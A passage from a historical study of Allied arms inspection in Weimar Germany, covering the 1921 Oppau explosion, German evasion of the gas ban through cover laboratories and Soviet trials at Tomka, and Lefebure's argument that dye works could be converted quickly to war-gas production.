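The Allies treated gas masks in a similar way. The historian Christian Haller explains in *Das Explosionsunglück in der BASF vom 21. September 1921* that they classed masks as military equipment and forbade the German army to have them. (He is not the chemist Albin Haller, whose diary recorded French plans for Oppau.) They still allowed some protective equipment in industry, such as in mining. The army did not buy masks again until 1928, the year after the Commission left, which suggests that the ban worked while the Commission was there to enforce it. Germany kept the ability to make masks because the mines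 still needed them.

After the treaty forced Germany to reorganise its military institutions, the army's testing office for explosives moved to the Interior Ministry on 1 April 1920 and became the Chemisch-Technische Reichsanstalt. In 1921 it employed 73 people, including 16 scientists, and had a department for explosives. Their expertise had civilian uses, as the Oppau explosion soon showed, but it was also part of Germany's war potential.

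### The acid plant at Oppau

For 1920 to 1922, Burns and Urquidi describe no ruling on any ammonia or nitric acid works and give no count of factories visited, chemical or otherwise. They rely largely on summaries written for the Allied leaders, which deal with "factories" and "war material" in general. The products BASF was selling still make the fate of its acid plant fairly clear.

BASF's *100th anniversary of the Oppau explosion* dates the start of a new fertiliser, ammonium sulphate nitrate, to roughly the end of the war. Half of it was ammonium sulphate and half ammonium nitrate, which a works cannot make without nitric acid. In September 1921 a single silo at Oppau held about 4,500 tons. The nitrate in it had required, in theory,

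2,250 × 63 / 80 ≈ 1,770 tons of nitric acid,

or nearly thirteen days of BASF's output in 1918. The acid almost certainly came from the firm's own wartime converters. So twenty months after the treaty came into force, BASF was still oxidising ammonia on a large scale. Either the inspectors had released the plant or they had never claimed it as war material.

The silo's contents had considerable military value. On a generous estimate, the shells that the treaty let Germany keep would have held 540 tons of explosive. The silo contained about four times that weight of ammonium nitrate, which German munitions makers had mixed with TNT during the war. BASF could have supplied them again simply by leaving out the sulphate. The army would still have needed TNT and a works to fill the shells, which an inspector could find much more easily than he could object to a fertiliser.

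BASF had converted its acid plant to peacetime use without dismantling anything, and could have switched it back to making war products almost immediately.

### The disclosures under Article 172

Article 172 gave Germany until 10 April 1920 to explain how it had made its wartime explosives and gases. On 30 December 1920 Foch's committee listed the article among those Germany had still not carried out. On 5 May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany accepted their demands on disarmament and reparations. By 13 August the committee could report that Germany had disclosed how it made explosives and chemicals. The disclosure came between eight and sixteen months late, and the threat probably helped to bring it about.

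Burns and Urquidi do not describe what the government in Berlin handed over, but it was probably not enough to run an ammonia works, since Brunner, Mond was relying on drawings it had bought in 1921 and France still needed German help years later.

The disclosures about gas probably added little to what Hartley's chemists had learned in 1919. Because the disclosures covered only wartime substances, they could not show whether a German firm was working on something new, and within six weeks one was suspected of doing so.

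### The explosion of September 1921

The silo of ammonium sulphate nitrate at Oppau blew up at 7.32 on the morning of 21 September 1921. According to Haller, the official death toll was 559. The explosion left a crater 165 metres long, 96 metres wide and more than 18 metres deep. BASF ruled out further explosions at 10.30 that morning and announced the same day which store had exploded and what was in it.

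Many people abroad did not believe the company. The Daily Telegraph said that Oppau had secretly been making a new gas of terrible explosive power. The Wall Street Journal wrote of a gas that could wipe out battalions and turn a battleship into a bomb. In Britain the Chemical Trade Journal suspected that BASF had mixed war explosives into the fertiliser and been experimenting with poison gas on a large scale. A French chemist, M. Chabanier, suggested that the Germans had disguised explosives as fertiliser during their retreat in 1918.

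The Boston Daily Globe rejected the story of a secret weapon within two days, and an American engineering journal called the mysterious gas a layman's explanation. Chabanier's idea was wrong but plausible at the time, because the Allies were still waiting for full lists of the arms and munitions that Germany had held at the armistice. Without those lists, nobody could say how much explosive was missing.

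The Times wanted an Allied commission to investigate because it expected deception from the German authorities. The Chemical Trade Journal also distrusted the French authorities, whose army occupied the area. The French journal Industrie Chimique called for experts from all the Allied countries. The trade press also had high hopes for a "General Bingham" and his technical staff, who never appeared. Haller could not identify this general and wondered whether the name was an indirect reference to Billingham, where Brunner, Mond was building its ammonia works. The general was probably the Bingham who headed the Commission's armaments branch, which would have been the obvious body to send.

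Eugène Lefèvre, writing in Industrie Chimique, thought experiments with a new explosive unlikely, because Oppau was not a powder factory and the Germans would never have chosen a works in the occupied zone to deceive the Allied control officers. His reasoning was sound for Oppau, but it did not rule out such experiments at Leuna, which had no Allied garrison. It also depended on readers trusting the French officers. The British journalists had not been inside the plant, and the presence of an ally's inspectors did little to reassure them.

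### What the investigators found

The German and Bavarian parliaments each set up a committee of inquiry, and prosecutors opened a case against three BASF managers for causing death by negligence. The inquiries examined BASF's practice of using small explosive charges to loosen fertiliser that had set hard in storage. The company had done this more than 20,000 times without trouble. Its chemists believed that ammonium nitrate could not explode when mixed with an equal weight of sulphate, and their own tests had seemed to confirm this.

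Early in 1921 BASF began drying the product by spraying the hot liquid into the silo through nozzles, instead of cooling and crystallising it in a screw machine. The experts considered this change the most plausible origin of the disaster. Parts of the heap may have ended up with too much nitrate, but BASF had tested the samples from this silo only for water. At a British discussion in 1924, R. Slade criticised the firm's checks. Henry Tizard replied that such an experienced company would not have let hundreds of tons build up with more than 70 per cent nitrate.

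The German parliamentary committee concluded that nobody could reliably determine the cause of the explosion. Everyone working in the silo had died. But the investigators dug the firm's operating and analysis books out of the rubble, worked out what had gone into the silo, and examined fertiliser that had survived. They also ruled out sabotage, since a bomber would have needed about 100 tons of explosive and would have had only a small outside staircase to stack it on. In Haller's account, none of the inquiries traced it to secret munitions.

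A suspicious Briton could have questioned the investigators' independence, because the leading expert, Hermann Kast, worked for the Chemisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, the army's former testing office. British tests were more independent. Government chemists, some of them at the explosives laboratory in Woolwich, obtained about a ton of the fertiliser, mostly from a neighbouring silo and partly from the one that had exploded, but could not make it detonate. This supported BASF's claim that it had thought the product safe. It was also evidence that Oppau's fertiliser was not a disguised explosive, at least in the neighbouring silo.

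Two other pieces of evidence point to an accident. The first is an earlier explosion at an explosives factory at Kriewald in Upper Silesia. On 26 July 1921, workers there used charges to loosen two wagonloads of pure ammonium nitrate, which exploded and killed 19 people. An inspector recommended banning the practice a month before the Oppau disaster, but his report was not published until the following May. The second is a debate in the German parliament on 28 September, in which left-wing deputies accused BASF of sacrificing its workers to profit and piecework. The deputies had reason to embarrass the company and had contacts among its employees, yet in Haller's summary of the debate they did not accuse it of making weapons.

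The case for a secret weapon was therefore very weak by 1924. It had never been strong, because the crater was where the fertiliser had been. But the rumours had reached the public within two days, about two years before the British results did. BASF resumed ammonia production after eleven weeks, and a British trade paper complained that the firm had not waited for the experts.

Oppau was probably the most closely watched chemical works in Germany, with a French garrison and many foreign visitors. The German government had also just satisfied Foch's committee about its wartime explosives and gases. This could persuade a French chemist who knew the site and trusted the officers there, but newspaper readers in London had only the word of BASF, the German government and the French army. Inspection could not reassure them until somebody they trusted had examined the fertiliser and published the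 results.

### Obstruction and the complaint about trade

The best descriptions of German obstruction come from the naval commission, whose reports Burns and Urquidi quote. In the spring of 1920 it accused the liaison officers of creating obstacles "at every turn" and of helping to hide war material. By June their attitude had improved. In January 1921 the commission complained that obstruction was increasing again and that the destruction of war material had almost stopped.

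During inspections on land, some liaison officers said they lacked the authority to answer questions, or delayed a visit, saying that a crowd might attack the inspectors. In August 1921 Foch's committee reported that the Germans were putting off the conversion of factories "under various pretexts" and warned that these factories could still make war material.

Some of the delays had good reasons, and a liaison officer who warned of trouble at a chemical works may have been telling the truth. Haller describes how armed men occupied Leuna in March 1921 until soldiers and police shelled the works and retook it, after which it stood idle for several weeks. Workers at Oppau had beaten members of BASF's board in May 1920, and unrest closed the plant for three weeks that autumn. Crowds also stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt and Passau in late 1922. Bingham, who reported both attacks, called them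 exceptions and credited the Germans for work that had otherwise gone smoothly.

Coal shortages also made inspection harder. Oppau received only 11,000 tons of coal in each of the last two months of 1919, when it should have had about 46,000. On 20 January 1920, ten days after the treaty came into force, BASF said it would have to shut the works. An inspector who went there that week could have measured the vessels, but he could have learned very little from the output about what the plant could produce with enough coal.

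The German complaint that disarmament was a cover for attacking trade came up in parliament after the explosion. Hermann Dietrich, a liberal deputy, said that English and French newspapers showed how foreigners would use the disaster to impose bans on German manufacturing. The left-wing deputy Hermann Remmele answered that Dietrich was turning a crime of profiteering into nationalist agitation.

Dietrich had some grounds for suspicion. Haller writes that many Allied commissions studied Oppau intensively to copy its methods. Major Theodore Sill, an American officer, had examined BASF for an inter-Allied commission in February and March 1919 and then joined an American chemical company. The British party in April 1919 had included men from Brunner, Mond.

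These examples date from before the Control Commission existed. Burns and Urquidi do not report that Nollet's officers passed secrets to manufacturers between 1920 and 1922. German firms could hardly be expected to see the difference, however, because an officer who asked how much nitric acid a plant could make was seeking information of both military and commercial value. Firms that did not want to answer could also use the complaint as an excuse.

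Burns and Urquidi cite later research in captured German documents, which found that the commissions had uncovered all the significant violations inside Germany in this first period. They sensibly caution that people who break treaties may not write documents for historians to find. An acid plant that made fertiliser would also not count as a violation, because it broke no rule, however quickly BASF could convert it back to war production.

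### British and French aims

The Allies agreed that Germany was behind schedule but disagreed about why. At San Remo in April 1920, Lloyd George said he believed in the German government's good faith. Alexandre Millerand, the French premier, replied that the Germans had "constantly told lies" and that another conversation would achieve nothing. The disagreement mattered because giving the Germans more time was reasonable if they were trying and failing, but would only help them if they were cheating.

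The inspectors could not settle the argument because they also disagreed. In a report for the Boulogne conference that June, Bingham said he could not point to any definite violation of the arms clauses apart from small matters, such as field guns that Krupp was making at Essen. He blamed the delays on "internal chaos". The fortifications branch thought the Germans were wasting time on purpose. Foch wanted to accuse Germany of "bad faith", but Lloyd George had the phrase changed to "lack of goodwill".

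In July 1920 the Allies gave Germany until January 1921 to reduce its army. When the deadline passed with much still undone, they met in Paris and nearly split openly. Lloyd George refused to include a threat to occupy the Ruhr in the official note, so the leaders agreed to leak the threat to the press. By May he had accepted a formal threat. Tanner (1992) concludes in *From Versailles to Baghdad* that the control of German arms divided the Allies and made the postwar order less stable.

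France was more suspicious of Germany than Britain was, but it held a contract that depended on BASF's engineers. The British government was readier to believe that Germany had disarmed, although British newspapers printed the wildest stories about Oppau. Neither government appears to have pressed the Commission to close the ammonia works.

By the summer of 1922 the Allies were willing to replace the Commission with a smaller body. They had already done this for aviation, where the new committee needed German permission for most of its inspections. In a note of 29 September they set five conditions:

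- bring the police into line with the treaty
- finish converting certain factories
- surrender the remaining surplus war material
- supply figures for the war material held at the armistice
- pass satisfactory laws on arms exports and conscription

None of the five mentioned gas or nitrogen, but two would still have helped an inspector of chemical works. Conversion covered any plant the Commission had already classed as military, and the armistice figures would have given the Commission a baseline for detecting hidden stocks of explosives and gas.

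The Germans replied that if they had carried out most of the treaty, any further supervision was a matter for the League of Nations. The US State Department's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army* records that the German delegation had already offered in 1919 to accept supervision only by the League, and that the Allies had refused.

### The general inspection and the withdrawal

The French and Belgian invasion of the Ruhr in January 1923 ended these talks. Germany responded with passive resistance, which stopped the Commission's work for nearly two years. French troops seized Oppau in May 1923 and could watch every building there, but no inspector could visit Leuna.

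The Allies insisted on a general inspection to find out what had happened in the meantime before they would reduce their controls. It began in September 1924 and ran into the following year, while the conditions of 1922 still stood. In January 1925 the Allies told Germany that they would not leave the Cologne zone that month, the earliest date the treaty allowed, because of its failures to disarm. The zone contained Bayer's Leverkusen dye works, so British troops could remain beside the plant because of failures unrelated to it, such as those in police reform or gun factories.

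The Allies now had something that Germany wanted, and the inspectors' findings mattered more than they had in 1920. But disarmament also became one item in a larger negotiation. In October 1925 Germany, France and Belgium agreed at Locarno to respect their common frontiers, with Britain and Italy as guarantors. The Allies left the northern zone in January 1926, and Germany joined the League that September.

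The last disputes ended in compromises. On 3 December 1926 the ambassadors set the size of the German police at 140,000 men, and nine days later the two sides signed a protocol for the Commission's withdrawal. They were still negotiating the meaning of "war material" seven years after the treaty came into force. According to the US State Department, negotiators reached an agreement on fortifications and war material on 31 January 1927, the day the Commission left.

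From February 1927, only Germans checked what German chemical works were making. In theory the League could investigate if its Council voted to do so, but Burns and Urquidi found that it never carried out an inspection in Germany and that no government asked for one.

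## German nitrogen capacity and secret gas work after the treaty

When the Control Commission left in January 1927, Germany could probably make more ammonia than in 1918, but the organisation that had supplied its army with gas was gone. This roughly met the terms of the treaty, which banned gas and did not mention ammonia. The inspectors had little effect on the growth in ammonia capacity but contributed more to the collapse of the gas programme. A shortage of money and the army's loss of interest also kept that programme from recovering.

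### Nitrogen output after the war

Ammonia figures from different years are easiest to compare as tons of nitrogen a year. Ammonia is 14 parts nitrogen in 17 by weight, so Oppau's wartime peak of 250 tons of ammonia a day corresponds to

250 × 14 / 17 × 365 ≈ 75,000 tons of nitrogen a year.

The other daily rates convert in the same way. They show what the works could make if they ran at that rate all year, which they seldom did.

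| Date | Oppau | Leuna | Both works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after Oppau opened in 1913 | 9,000 | Not built | 9,000 |
| 1918 | 75,000 | 120,000 | 195,000 |
| Patart's forecast of 1922 | No separate figure | No separate figure | 300,000 |

Patart forecast that the two works would soon make a third more nitrogen than Germany had consumed from all sources in 1913. He was promoting the process in France and may have been too optimistic, but BASF's fertiliser sales in 1925 also suggest a large output. His forecast is the best guide to the mid-1920s, but it cannot be used for 1930. The evidence for that year is indirect. France limited fertiliser imports in 1931, which it would hardly have needed to do if foreign works had been short of nitrogen.

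Coal shortages, unrest and the explosion of 1921 held back production. At the end of 1919 Oppau was receiving about a quarter of the coal it needed. If output fell in proportion, the works was making some 60 tons of ammonia a day instead of 250. The eleven weeks without ammonia after the explosion reduced output by at most about 16,000 tons of nitrogen, or 8 per cent of what the two works could have made in a year at their 1918 rates.

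The growth came mainly from demand for fertiliser, as BASF could now replace all the nitrogen Germany had once bought from Chile. Some of the new capacity may have begun as wartime construction, since Travis counts Germany among the countries still expanding or planning huge nitrogen factories at the armistice.

After the war, Hoechst closed nitric acid plants for commercial reasons. These closures were probably the largest single cut in Germany's capacity to make explosives, because Hoechst had nearly three-quarters of the two big producers' combined nitric acid capacity.

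### Gas research under other names

The inspectors could deal with gas more easily because the treaty named it. *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history of chemical and biological weapons by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, credits the Control Commission with destroying the manufacturing and administrative system behind Germany's wartime gas programme. Germany closed the factories that made gas weapons and destroyed surplus stocks. The closures must have covered special plant and shell-filling sites rather than whole dye works, since Bayer, BASF and Hoechst all stayed open.

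About 1,000 German scientists were working on gas by the end of the war, according to *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017). Fritz Haber's institute in Berlin employed some 2,000 people, including technicians and temporary staff. Its military work officially ended in 1919.

Before the war was over, Haber was already planning to continue military gas research under the cover of pest control, and he managed to save a small part of it. He expected the Allies to forbid the military work and did not want to give them a pretext for closing his whole institute. He therefore moved its pharmacology department to the state's biological institute for agriculture and forestry, where it operated as a zoological laboratory. The army secretly paid the running costs, and the laboratory tested poisons for both pest control and war.

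An inspector who visited the laboratory would have found scientists doing genuine pest research, and could have exposed the arrangement only by tracing the money. Though small, the laboratory kept a few people in practice. Wolfgang Wirth, an assistant there, also did gas research for the army, both in Germany and in connection with its secret collaboration with the Soviet Union. By 1936 he was in the army's chemical warfare department.

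The army also kept a gas protection depot, in Berlin until 1921 and then in Hanover, where former members of Haber's institute maintained wartime masks. SIPRI says that this work was permitted and that the army bought new masks from industry. This is hard to reconcile with Haller's account, in which the Allies banned army masks and the army bought none until 1928. The inspectors may have tolerated the upkeep of old masks, or the depot's staff may not have shown them everything.

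More research became possible after 1924, as the Commission's supervision weakened. In 1926 the army opened four new depots for protective equipment and a central gas laboratory in the citadel at Spandau, on the edge of Berlin. The laboratory's first large project was a better mask. In the same year a technical university in Berlin began supplying small quantities of war gas for testing equipment, and at about the same time it began looking for new gases. The Commission was still in Germany but had done little inspecting since its general inspection of 1924 and 1925.

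### Hugo Stoltzenberg in Spain and the Soviet Union

The chemist and businessman Hugo Stoltzenberg entered the gas trade by helping to dispose of leftover war gas, which the Allies wanted Germany to get rid of. *Chemische Fabrik Stoltzenberg*, a history of his firm, begins its account of his career with work at Breloh, on the Lüneburg Heath in northern Germany, and a company called Kampfstoff-Verwertung. The name means roughly "war gas utilisation", which suggests salvage more than destruction. The work gave Stoltzenberg experience that he could sell to governments the treaty did not bind.

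Stoltzenberg had his greatest success with Spain, whose army was fighting a rebellion in the Rif, a mountainous region of northern Morocco. Under an agreement signed in July 1922, he sold Spain gas and directed the building of a military gas factory near Madrid. Spanish forces used gas in Morocco. The history of the firm lists Spain among the projects he carried out with the German army between 1922 and 1926, so the army was also involved in the deal.

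Spain might have used gas in Morocco even if Stoltzenberg had been stopped. In the summer of 1921, a year before his agreement, the Spanish army had tested ammunition filled with chemicals from France, and a French general was running the Control Commission. Spain concealed its gas war for more than half a century, and researchers began to uncover it only in 1990.

It is also unclear how much of this business the treaty forbade. The treaty barred Germany from making gas or exporting war material, so selling Spain gas made in Germany would have been a violation. But a German who designed a factory in Spain was mainly exporting knowledge. Burns and Urquidi suggest that private firms could legally make forbidden weapons abroad, even with money from the German armed forces. They cite a Dutch company that designed submarines with a subsidy from the German navy.

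Stoltzenberg's Soviet project did badly. In the early 1920s the German and Soviet armies were negotiating over joint work on several weapons, including gas. They formed a company to make gas at Trotsk, near Samara on the Volga, and Stoltzenberg was to supply the plant. SIPRI found that the factory was not complete until 1928, and that on the German side it seems to have been more of a commercial venture than a project the army cared about. Vandenbroeck, in an online history, reports that in 1925 the company, Bersol, was making superphosphate fertiliser and only small quantities of gas, the opposite of the switch from fertiliser to weapons that the Allies had feared.

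In March 1926 the Soviet deputy war commissar, Unshlikht, was still talking about vast plans for gas production. SIPRI suspects he may only have been trying to keep the Germans interested.

### The gas trials at Tomka

Tomka was the army's own project and a more serious one. By 1926 the army needed a large gas testing ground, which it could hardly have hidden in Germany. It considered a joint project with Hungary but had more confidence in the Soviet Union. At the end of 1927 the two armies agreed to set up an experimental station at Shikhany, near Volsk on the Volga, under the code name Tomka. They were running trials there by the summer of 1928.

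The German party had about thirty members, including scientists, technicians, pilots and mechanics, and brought much of its own equipment, the materials for its barracks and even its food. Most of the Germans went home in winter, when snow and extreme cold stopped the experiments. One or two Soviet scientists worked with each German scientist, and the Soviet side received copies of all the German results. The two groups lived apart, and Cossack troops guarded the camp.

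The staff worked mainly on mustard gas and on protection against it. SIPRI concludes that the trials substantially improved German expertise. The army's leaders nevertheless remained largely uninterested. When the Soviet war commissar, Voroshilov, offered to pay half the cost of enlarging the station, the German army could not raise the other half. In 1931 its planning staff considered recommending that Germany do without offensive gas weapons, even as a precaution against an enemy using them first. The army's weapons office disagreed. In the spring of 1933 the Germans took down their barracks and left.

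The Soviet side may have gained more. NTI's *Russia Chemical Overview* says that German scientists introduced their Soviet colleagues to better technology and production methods, and that by the 1930s the Soviet programme no longer lagged behind those of other industrial powers. Soviet scientists told SIPRI's researchers that published accounts of the collaboration did "not correspond to facts", though SIPRI does not report what they thought the facts were. If NTI is right, the ban on German testing unintentionally pushed German specialists into teaching the Soviets.

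### What the Allies discovered

Germany's military links with the Soviet Union became public in 1926, but the two armies still agreed the following year to hold trials at Tomka. They kept the project secret, and German participants who talked about it risked the death penalty. Most of what historians know about it comes from German documents and the recollections of people who worked there.

The German army had tried to keep the government out of the Soviet negotiations. In September 1922 its commander, General Hans von Seeckt, wrote that the government must not take part or even have "official knowledge" of them. Burns and Urquidi cite later research that found leading ministers in every cabinet of the 1920s knew about the army's secret activities, at least in general terms, and that some supported them. An Allied protest to Berlin would therefore have reached ministers who knew something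 about the activities but could truthfully say that the government had not authorised the details.

The inspectors found a great deal inside Germany. They made almost 800 visits in the first six weeks of the general inspection of 1924. In June 1925 the Allies sent Germany a list of thirteen violations, which included unconverted factories and missing documents on production but had no separate heading for gas. Krupp began to demolish its large gun-making plant that October. By November Foch's committee accepted that Germany was making "genuine efforts". It no longer disputed unconverted factories, only the General Staff, the police and secret military associations.

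After 1927 the Allies relied on military attachés, intelligence and the German press for information. In January 1930 General Milne, the head of the British army, circulated a report on Germany that listed eight kinds of violation, including chemical warfare. An American attaché in Paris wrote the same year that concealed gas manufacture was among the reasons the French distrusted Germany. The British and French armies therefore knew or suspected that Germany was doing forbidden gas work, but by then the British government was refusing to join formal protests, arguing that violations were a matter for the League.

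Burns and Urquidi conclude that intelligence officers were as good at finding violations as the Commission had been, and that both were remarkably effective. This is convincing for barracks and illegal recruits, which were hard to hide in Germany, but less so for gas. They say the Commission missed nothing significant, though they acknowledge that it did not learn of the early Soviet contacts. They can reasonably call a negotiation insignificant, but a testing station with thirty staff in the Soviet Union is harder to dismiss, and no inspector could have visited it because the Commission had no powers there.

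They also find that Germany did not step up its illegal activities after the Commission left. The timing of the gas work fits this finding poorly, since the Spandau laboratory opened in the Commission's last full year and the Tomka agreement followed at the end of the next. But the plans for joint work dated from 1922, and money was a constant obstacle. The withdrawal may have made little difference, since the project was always going to be carried out abroad.

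### Weapons, delay and industrial capacity

Historians often judge the results of disarmament by different measures. The Commission did well when judged by the number of weapons destroyed. In August 1921 Foch's committee reported that the designated arms had all been destroyed and that ammunition stocks were down to treaty levels. Some surplus material remained in dispute for years, but nobody has shown that Germany kept a large hidden stock of gas.

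Delay is harder to measure because it depends on what Germany would have done without the treaty. Burns and Urquidi judge that the evasions of 1920 to 1932 added little to Germany's military strength, and that the army gained more from legal means such as careful recruiting, good leadership and discipline. War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* argues almost the opposite, that Hitler could not have launched his wars of conquest without the technical results of the collaboration with the Soviet Union.

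The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because secret research could have mattered little in 1932 and a great deal in 1939. A design or a trained engineer adds almost nothing to an army until a factory builds the weapon. *Sowing the Wind* makes its argument about the collaboration as a whole. The argument is weak for gas, because the army had little interest in what its staff at Tomka had learned, and Germany did not use gas on the battlefield in its campaigns of conquest.

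Tanner addresses a political question in his UNIDIR study. He blames arms control for dividing the Allies and argues that controls imposed by force cannot grow into lasting agreements. The second argument may be right, and the events of 1933 to 1935 support it, but it does not show how many years Germany needed to rebuild a gas industry.

According to SIPRI, Germany was in no position to consider starting gas warfare until well after 1934, and before then it would have struggled even to protect its own troops. Large-scale production began only in 1938. The main mustard gas factory was at Ammendorf, near Halle. Friedrich and colleagues report that the state and two chemical firms signed the contract for it in September 1935 and that production began 32 months later, in May 1938. By comparison, BASF, which already had an ammonia plant running, took about seven months to convert to acid production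 during the First World War.

When war broke out in 1939, Germany had about 12,000 tons of war gas, most of it not yet in weapons. German firms would have made that much in four months at the First World War production rate Lefebure gave, or in seven months at the lower rate implied by Norris's figures.

Much of this delay may have had nothing to do with inspection. Nobody inspected British gas factories, yet Britain apparently did not resume large-scale production until the winter of 1938–39, and had only about 500 tons of mustard gas when the war began. The United States had a similar amount of all gases when it entered the war. Governments that were free to stockpile gas in the 1920s mostly chose not to, partly because of public revulsion and tight budgets, and Germany might have done the same without the treaty.

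Britain spent more than £2 million on gas research and development between 1919 and 1935 and kept its experimental station at Porton. Germany lost its equivalent station and had to borrow a test site on the Volga, so the treaty probably delayed German research and training more than it delayed production. After 1934, some of the Germans rebuilding the programme believed they were at least fifteen years behind their likely enemies. They were badly wrong about stocks, since Germany had more than twenty times as much gas as Britain by 1939, but their belief probably helped make Hitler cautious about using gas.

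Disarmament achieved least in limiting industrial capacity. The ammonia works had grown, BASF was still oxidising ammonia for fertiliser, and the dye firms kept their laboratories and general-purpose vessels. In 1925 BASF, Bayer and Hoechst merged with other firms to form IG Farben, whose subsidiaries later built and ran several of the new gas factories. In the 1930s an IG Farben chemist discovered the first nerve gas by chance, which no inspection of wartime gas plant could have prevented. The army learned of the discovery because a 1935 decree required industry to send in samples of highly toxic substances.

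### What Germany lacked in 1933

When Hitler took power in January 1933, Germany had no useful stock of war gas, no factories built to make it in quantity, and few soldiers trained to use it. It was also about to lose its only large testing ground, and in 1934 the army chose a replacement at Raubkammer on the Lüneburg Heath, near Breloh, where Stoltzenberg had started out.

Inspection explains why most of these things were missing in 1927. The Commission had made Germany give up special plant and surplus gas, and its presence had made open testing impossible. Inspection explains much less of why they were still missing in 1933, long after the inspectors had left. SIPRI thinks that reviving the gas programme would have required burdensome construction, training and development. This is probably right for mustard gas and for filling weapons, but overstates the difficulty for phosgene, which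 the dye industry used routinely. The army mainly lacked money and a desire for gas weapons, and the new government supplied both after 1934.

In 1933 Germany had enough fixed nitrogen for explosives, because a government planning for war could now count on ammonia from Oppau and Leuna from the first day of fighting. Its shortages were in guns, shell-filling works and trained men, all of which the treaty had restricted directly.

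## The argument over limiting the chemical industry itself

Victor Lefebure, the former British gas officer, thought the Allies were disarming the wrong thing. Lefebure dated the preface to *The Riddle of the Rhine* October 1920, when the Control Commission was in its first year. His argument has four steps:

1. Ordinary dye works can make war gas.
2. They can switch to it quickly, and an inspector will probably not notice.
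3. Germany has most of the world's dye works.
4. A treaty that bans weapons but leaves the dye industry where it is therefore leaves Germany armed.

He added that general disarmament would make the problem worse. Gas matters less when both sides have plenty of artillery. If every country cut its guns to what a police force needs, the one that could still make gas would have a much larger advantage. Marshal Foch agreed and wrote the book's preface.

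### Why gas is harder to control than guns

Lefebure started by comparing chemicals with machines. A field gun or a tank has many special parts, so a country needs special factories to make and assemble them, large trials to improve the weapon, and time to train crews. An inspector can look for all of these. But a chemist can discover a new gas with a few beakers, and making a complicated molecule does not necessarily take complicated equipment. German firms made their arsenic gases in much simpler equipment than they needed for oleum, a concentrated form of sulphuric acid.

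He then imagined a gas made in four steps, with only the last giving a poisonous product. The earlier steps would resemble those for some dye or drug. A firm could stop after the third, store the intermediate, and finish the work when war came. BASF had done much the same during the war, when it worked on an arsenic compound in an ordinary azo dye shed. The material was not especially poisonous at that stage, so the workers needed no unusual precautions that might have revealed what they were doing.

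Policing such an industry would take a great many inspectors. Bayer's works at Leverkusen had twenty large blocks, and Lefebure thought that one block producing dyes or finished products might be making a hundred compounds at once, each in two to four stages, for a total of 200 to 400 operations. Much of the material moved through closed apparatus, so inspectors would have to take samples and test them. They would need to know the processes as well as the factory's own staff did. The Rhine works were also only a small part of the world's chemical industry.

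Some advocates of disarmament disagreed. The British MP David Davies wanted a general staff under the League of Nations to inspect munitions factories. He thought it would be easy to stop a country making gas, tanks, aeroplanes or submarines, but hard to stop it making rifles. Lefebure replied that gas was the outstanding example of a weapon whose manufacture is hard to prevent. He had the stronger argument about manufacture, at least for gases that can be made with ordinary dye-making equipment.

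Lefebure was less convincing about how an army would get the gas into weapons once it was made. His answer was the Livens projector, a simple mortar that soldiers dug into the ground. An ordinary tube works could make both the projector and its bomb. The latest German type had a range of well over a mile, which made it useful against a trench but no substitute for artillery. Most of Germany's war gas was still not in weapons in 1939, which suggests that Lefebure underestimated the difficulty of this stage.

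### How quickly the works converted

According to Lefebure, the German dye factories had taken forty years to develop, but many of their plants were producing gas within forty days, and others within forty hours. Norris recorded when production of most of the gases began, so his dates can be compared with what the two men reported about the plant.

| Gas | Works | Production began | What the works had to add |
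|---|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | Bayer and BASF | Before the war | More capacity, but no new process |
| Diphosgene | Bayer | June 1915 | Special chlorination and distillation plant |
| Chlorpicrin | Hoechst | Summer 1916 | Nothing |
| Diphenylchlorarsine, an arsenic compound that causes sneezing | Hoechst | May 1917 | Little or nothing |
| Mustard gas | BASF and Bayer | July 1917 | 75 more units at BASF, copied from its indigo plant |

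The firms probably started on each gas when the army asked for it, rather than starting with the gases that needed the least new plant. Phosgene, which needed little, did come first, but Bayer was making diphosgene in special plant a year before Hoechst made chlorpicrin in its existing indigo plant, and almost two years before Hoechst made the arsenic compound. Working out how long conversion took therefore requires the date of the army's order as well as the date production started, and neither Norris nor Lefebure gives an order date for any of these gases.

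Bayer was making diphosgene ten months after the war began, so unless it had prepared in peacetime, converting its plant took at most ten months. It was making xylyl bromide, a tear gas, by March or April 1915, which gives a limit of about eight months.

The figures for explosives are better. Bayer converted dye-making facilities to TNT production in six weeks, close to Lefebure's forty days, but BASF needed about seven months to start making concentrated nitric acid. Lefebure's forty hours is believable for phosgene, which the dye makers already had. He claimed that the Germans had succeeded with mustard gas "in weeks", but BASF had to install dozens of units, and he did not say when the work started.

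The Allies' difficulties are better evidence for his case. Britain recognised in February 1918 that it needed the arsenic gases, but had none at the front when the war ended nine months later. Hoechst and BASF, meanwhile, had been making them in dye buildings.

The comparison is less clear for mustard gas. Britain and France both wanted it from July 1917. The French had mastered production and shell filling by June 1918, while Britain took more than a year. By Lefebure's own account, Britain lost five or six months trying to copy the German process, partly because a Midlands firm had some experience with one of the intermediates from work on the anaesthetic novocain, before switching to a shorter route. Some of the British delay came from choosing the wrong process, though a country with more experience of dye making might have chosen better or made the German process work.

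The British dye maker Levinstein took the new reaction from the laboratory to successful manufacture between the spring and July of 1918. (Lefebure writes 1917 but must mean 1918, since he also says that British research began in July 1917.) So an experienced dye firm could convert in a few months, even to a process it had never used.

The United States instead built an arsenal at Edgewood, with its own chlorine plant and equipment to fill more than 200,000 shells and bombs a day. The arsenal was just reaching full capacity at the armistice, nineteen months after the country entered the war. A country could therefore make gas without a large dye industry if it had money and time. General Fries, who ran the American gas service, nevertheless wanted to rely on ordinary chemical firms in any future war, because he thought they could produce more gas sooner.

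Quick conversion could also make workers ill, which might have alerted an inspector. Bayer's diphosgene workers suffered from chest and heart trouble, and Norris learned that as many as a third were sometimes absent through sickness. Two or three died, though his informant would not admit that the gas was necessarily the cause. A doctor reading the works' sick list might have noticed diphosgene production more easily than a chemist inspecting its pipes. A sick list would not have revealed production of the arsenic compound, since Hoechst reported no serious poisoning from it.

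In the 1930s Germany did not convert to poison gas production nearly as fast as Lefebure had feared. Its main mustard gas factory took 32 months from contract to production, even though the country still had a large dye industry. A government at peace had time to build a proper factory, and might have moved faster in an emergency. The faster conversions of 1915 took place in a country at war that was willing to interrupt civilian production and put its workers at risk.

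### How complete the German monopoly was

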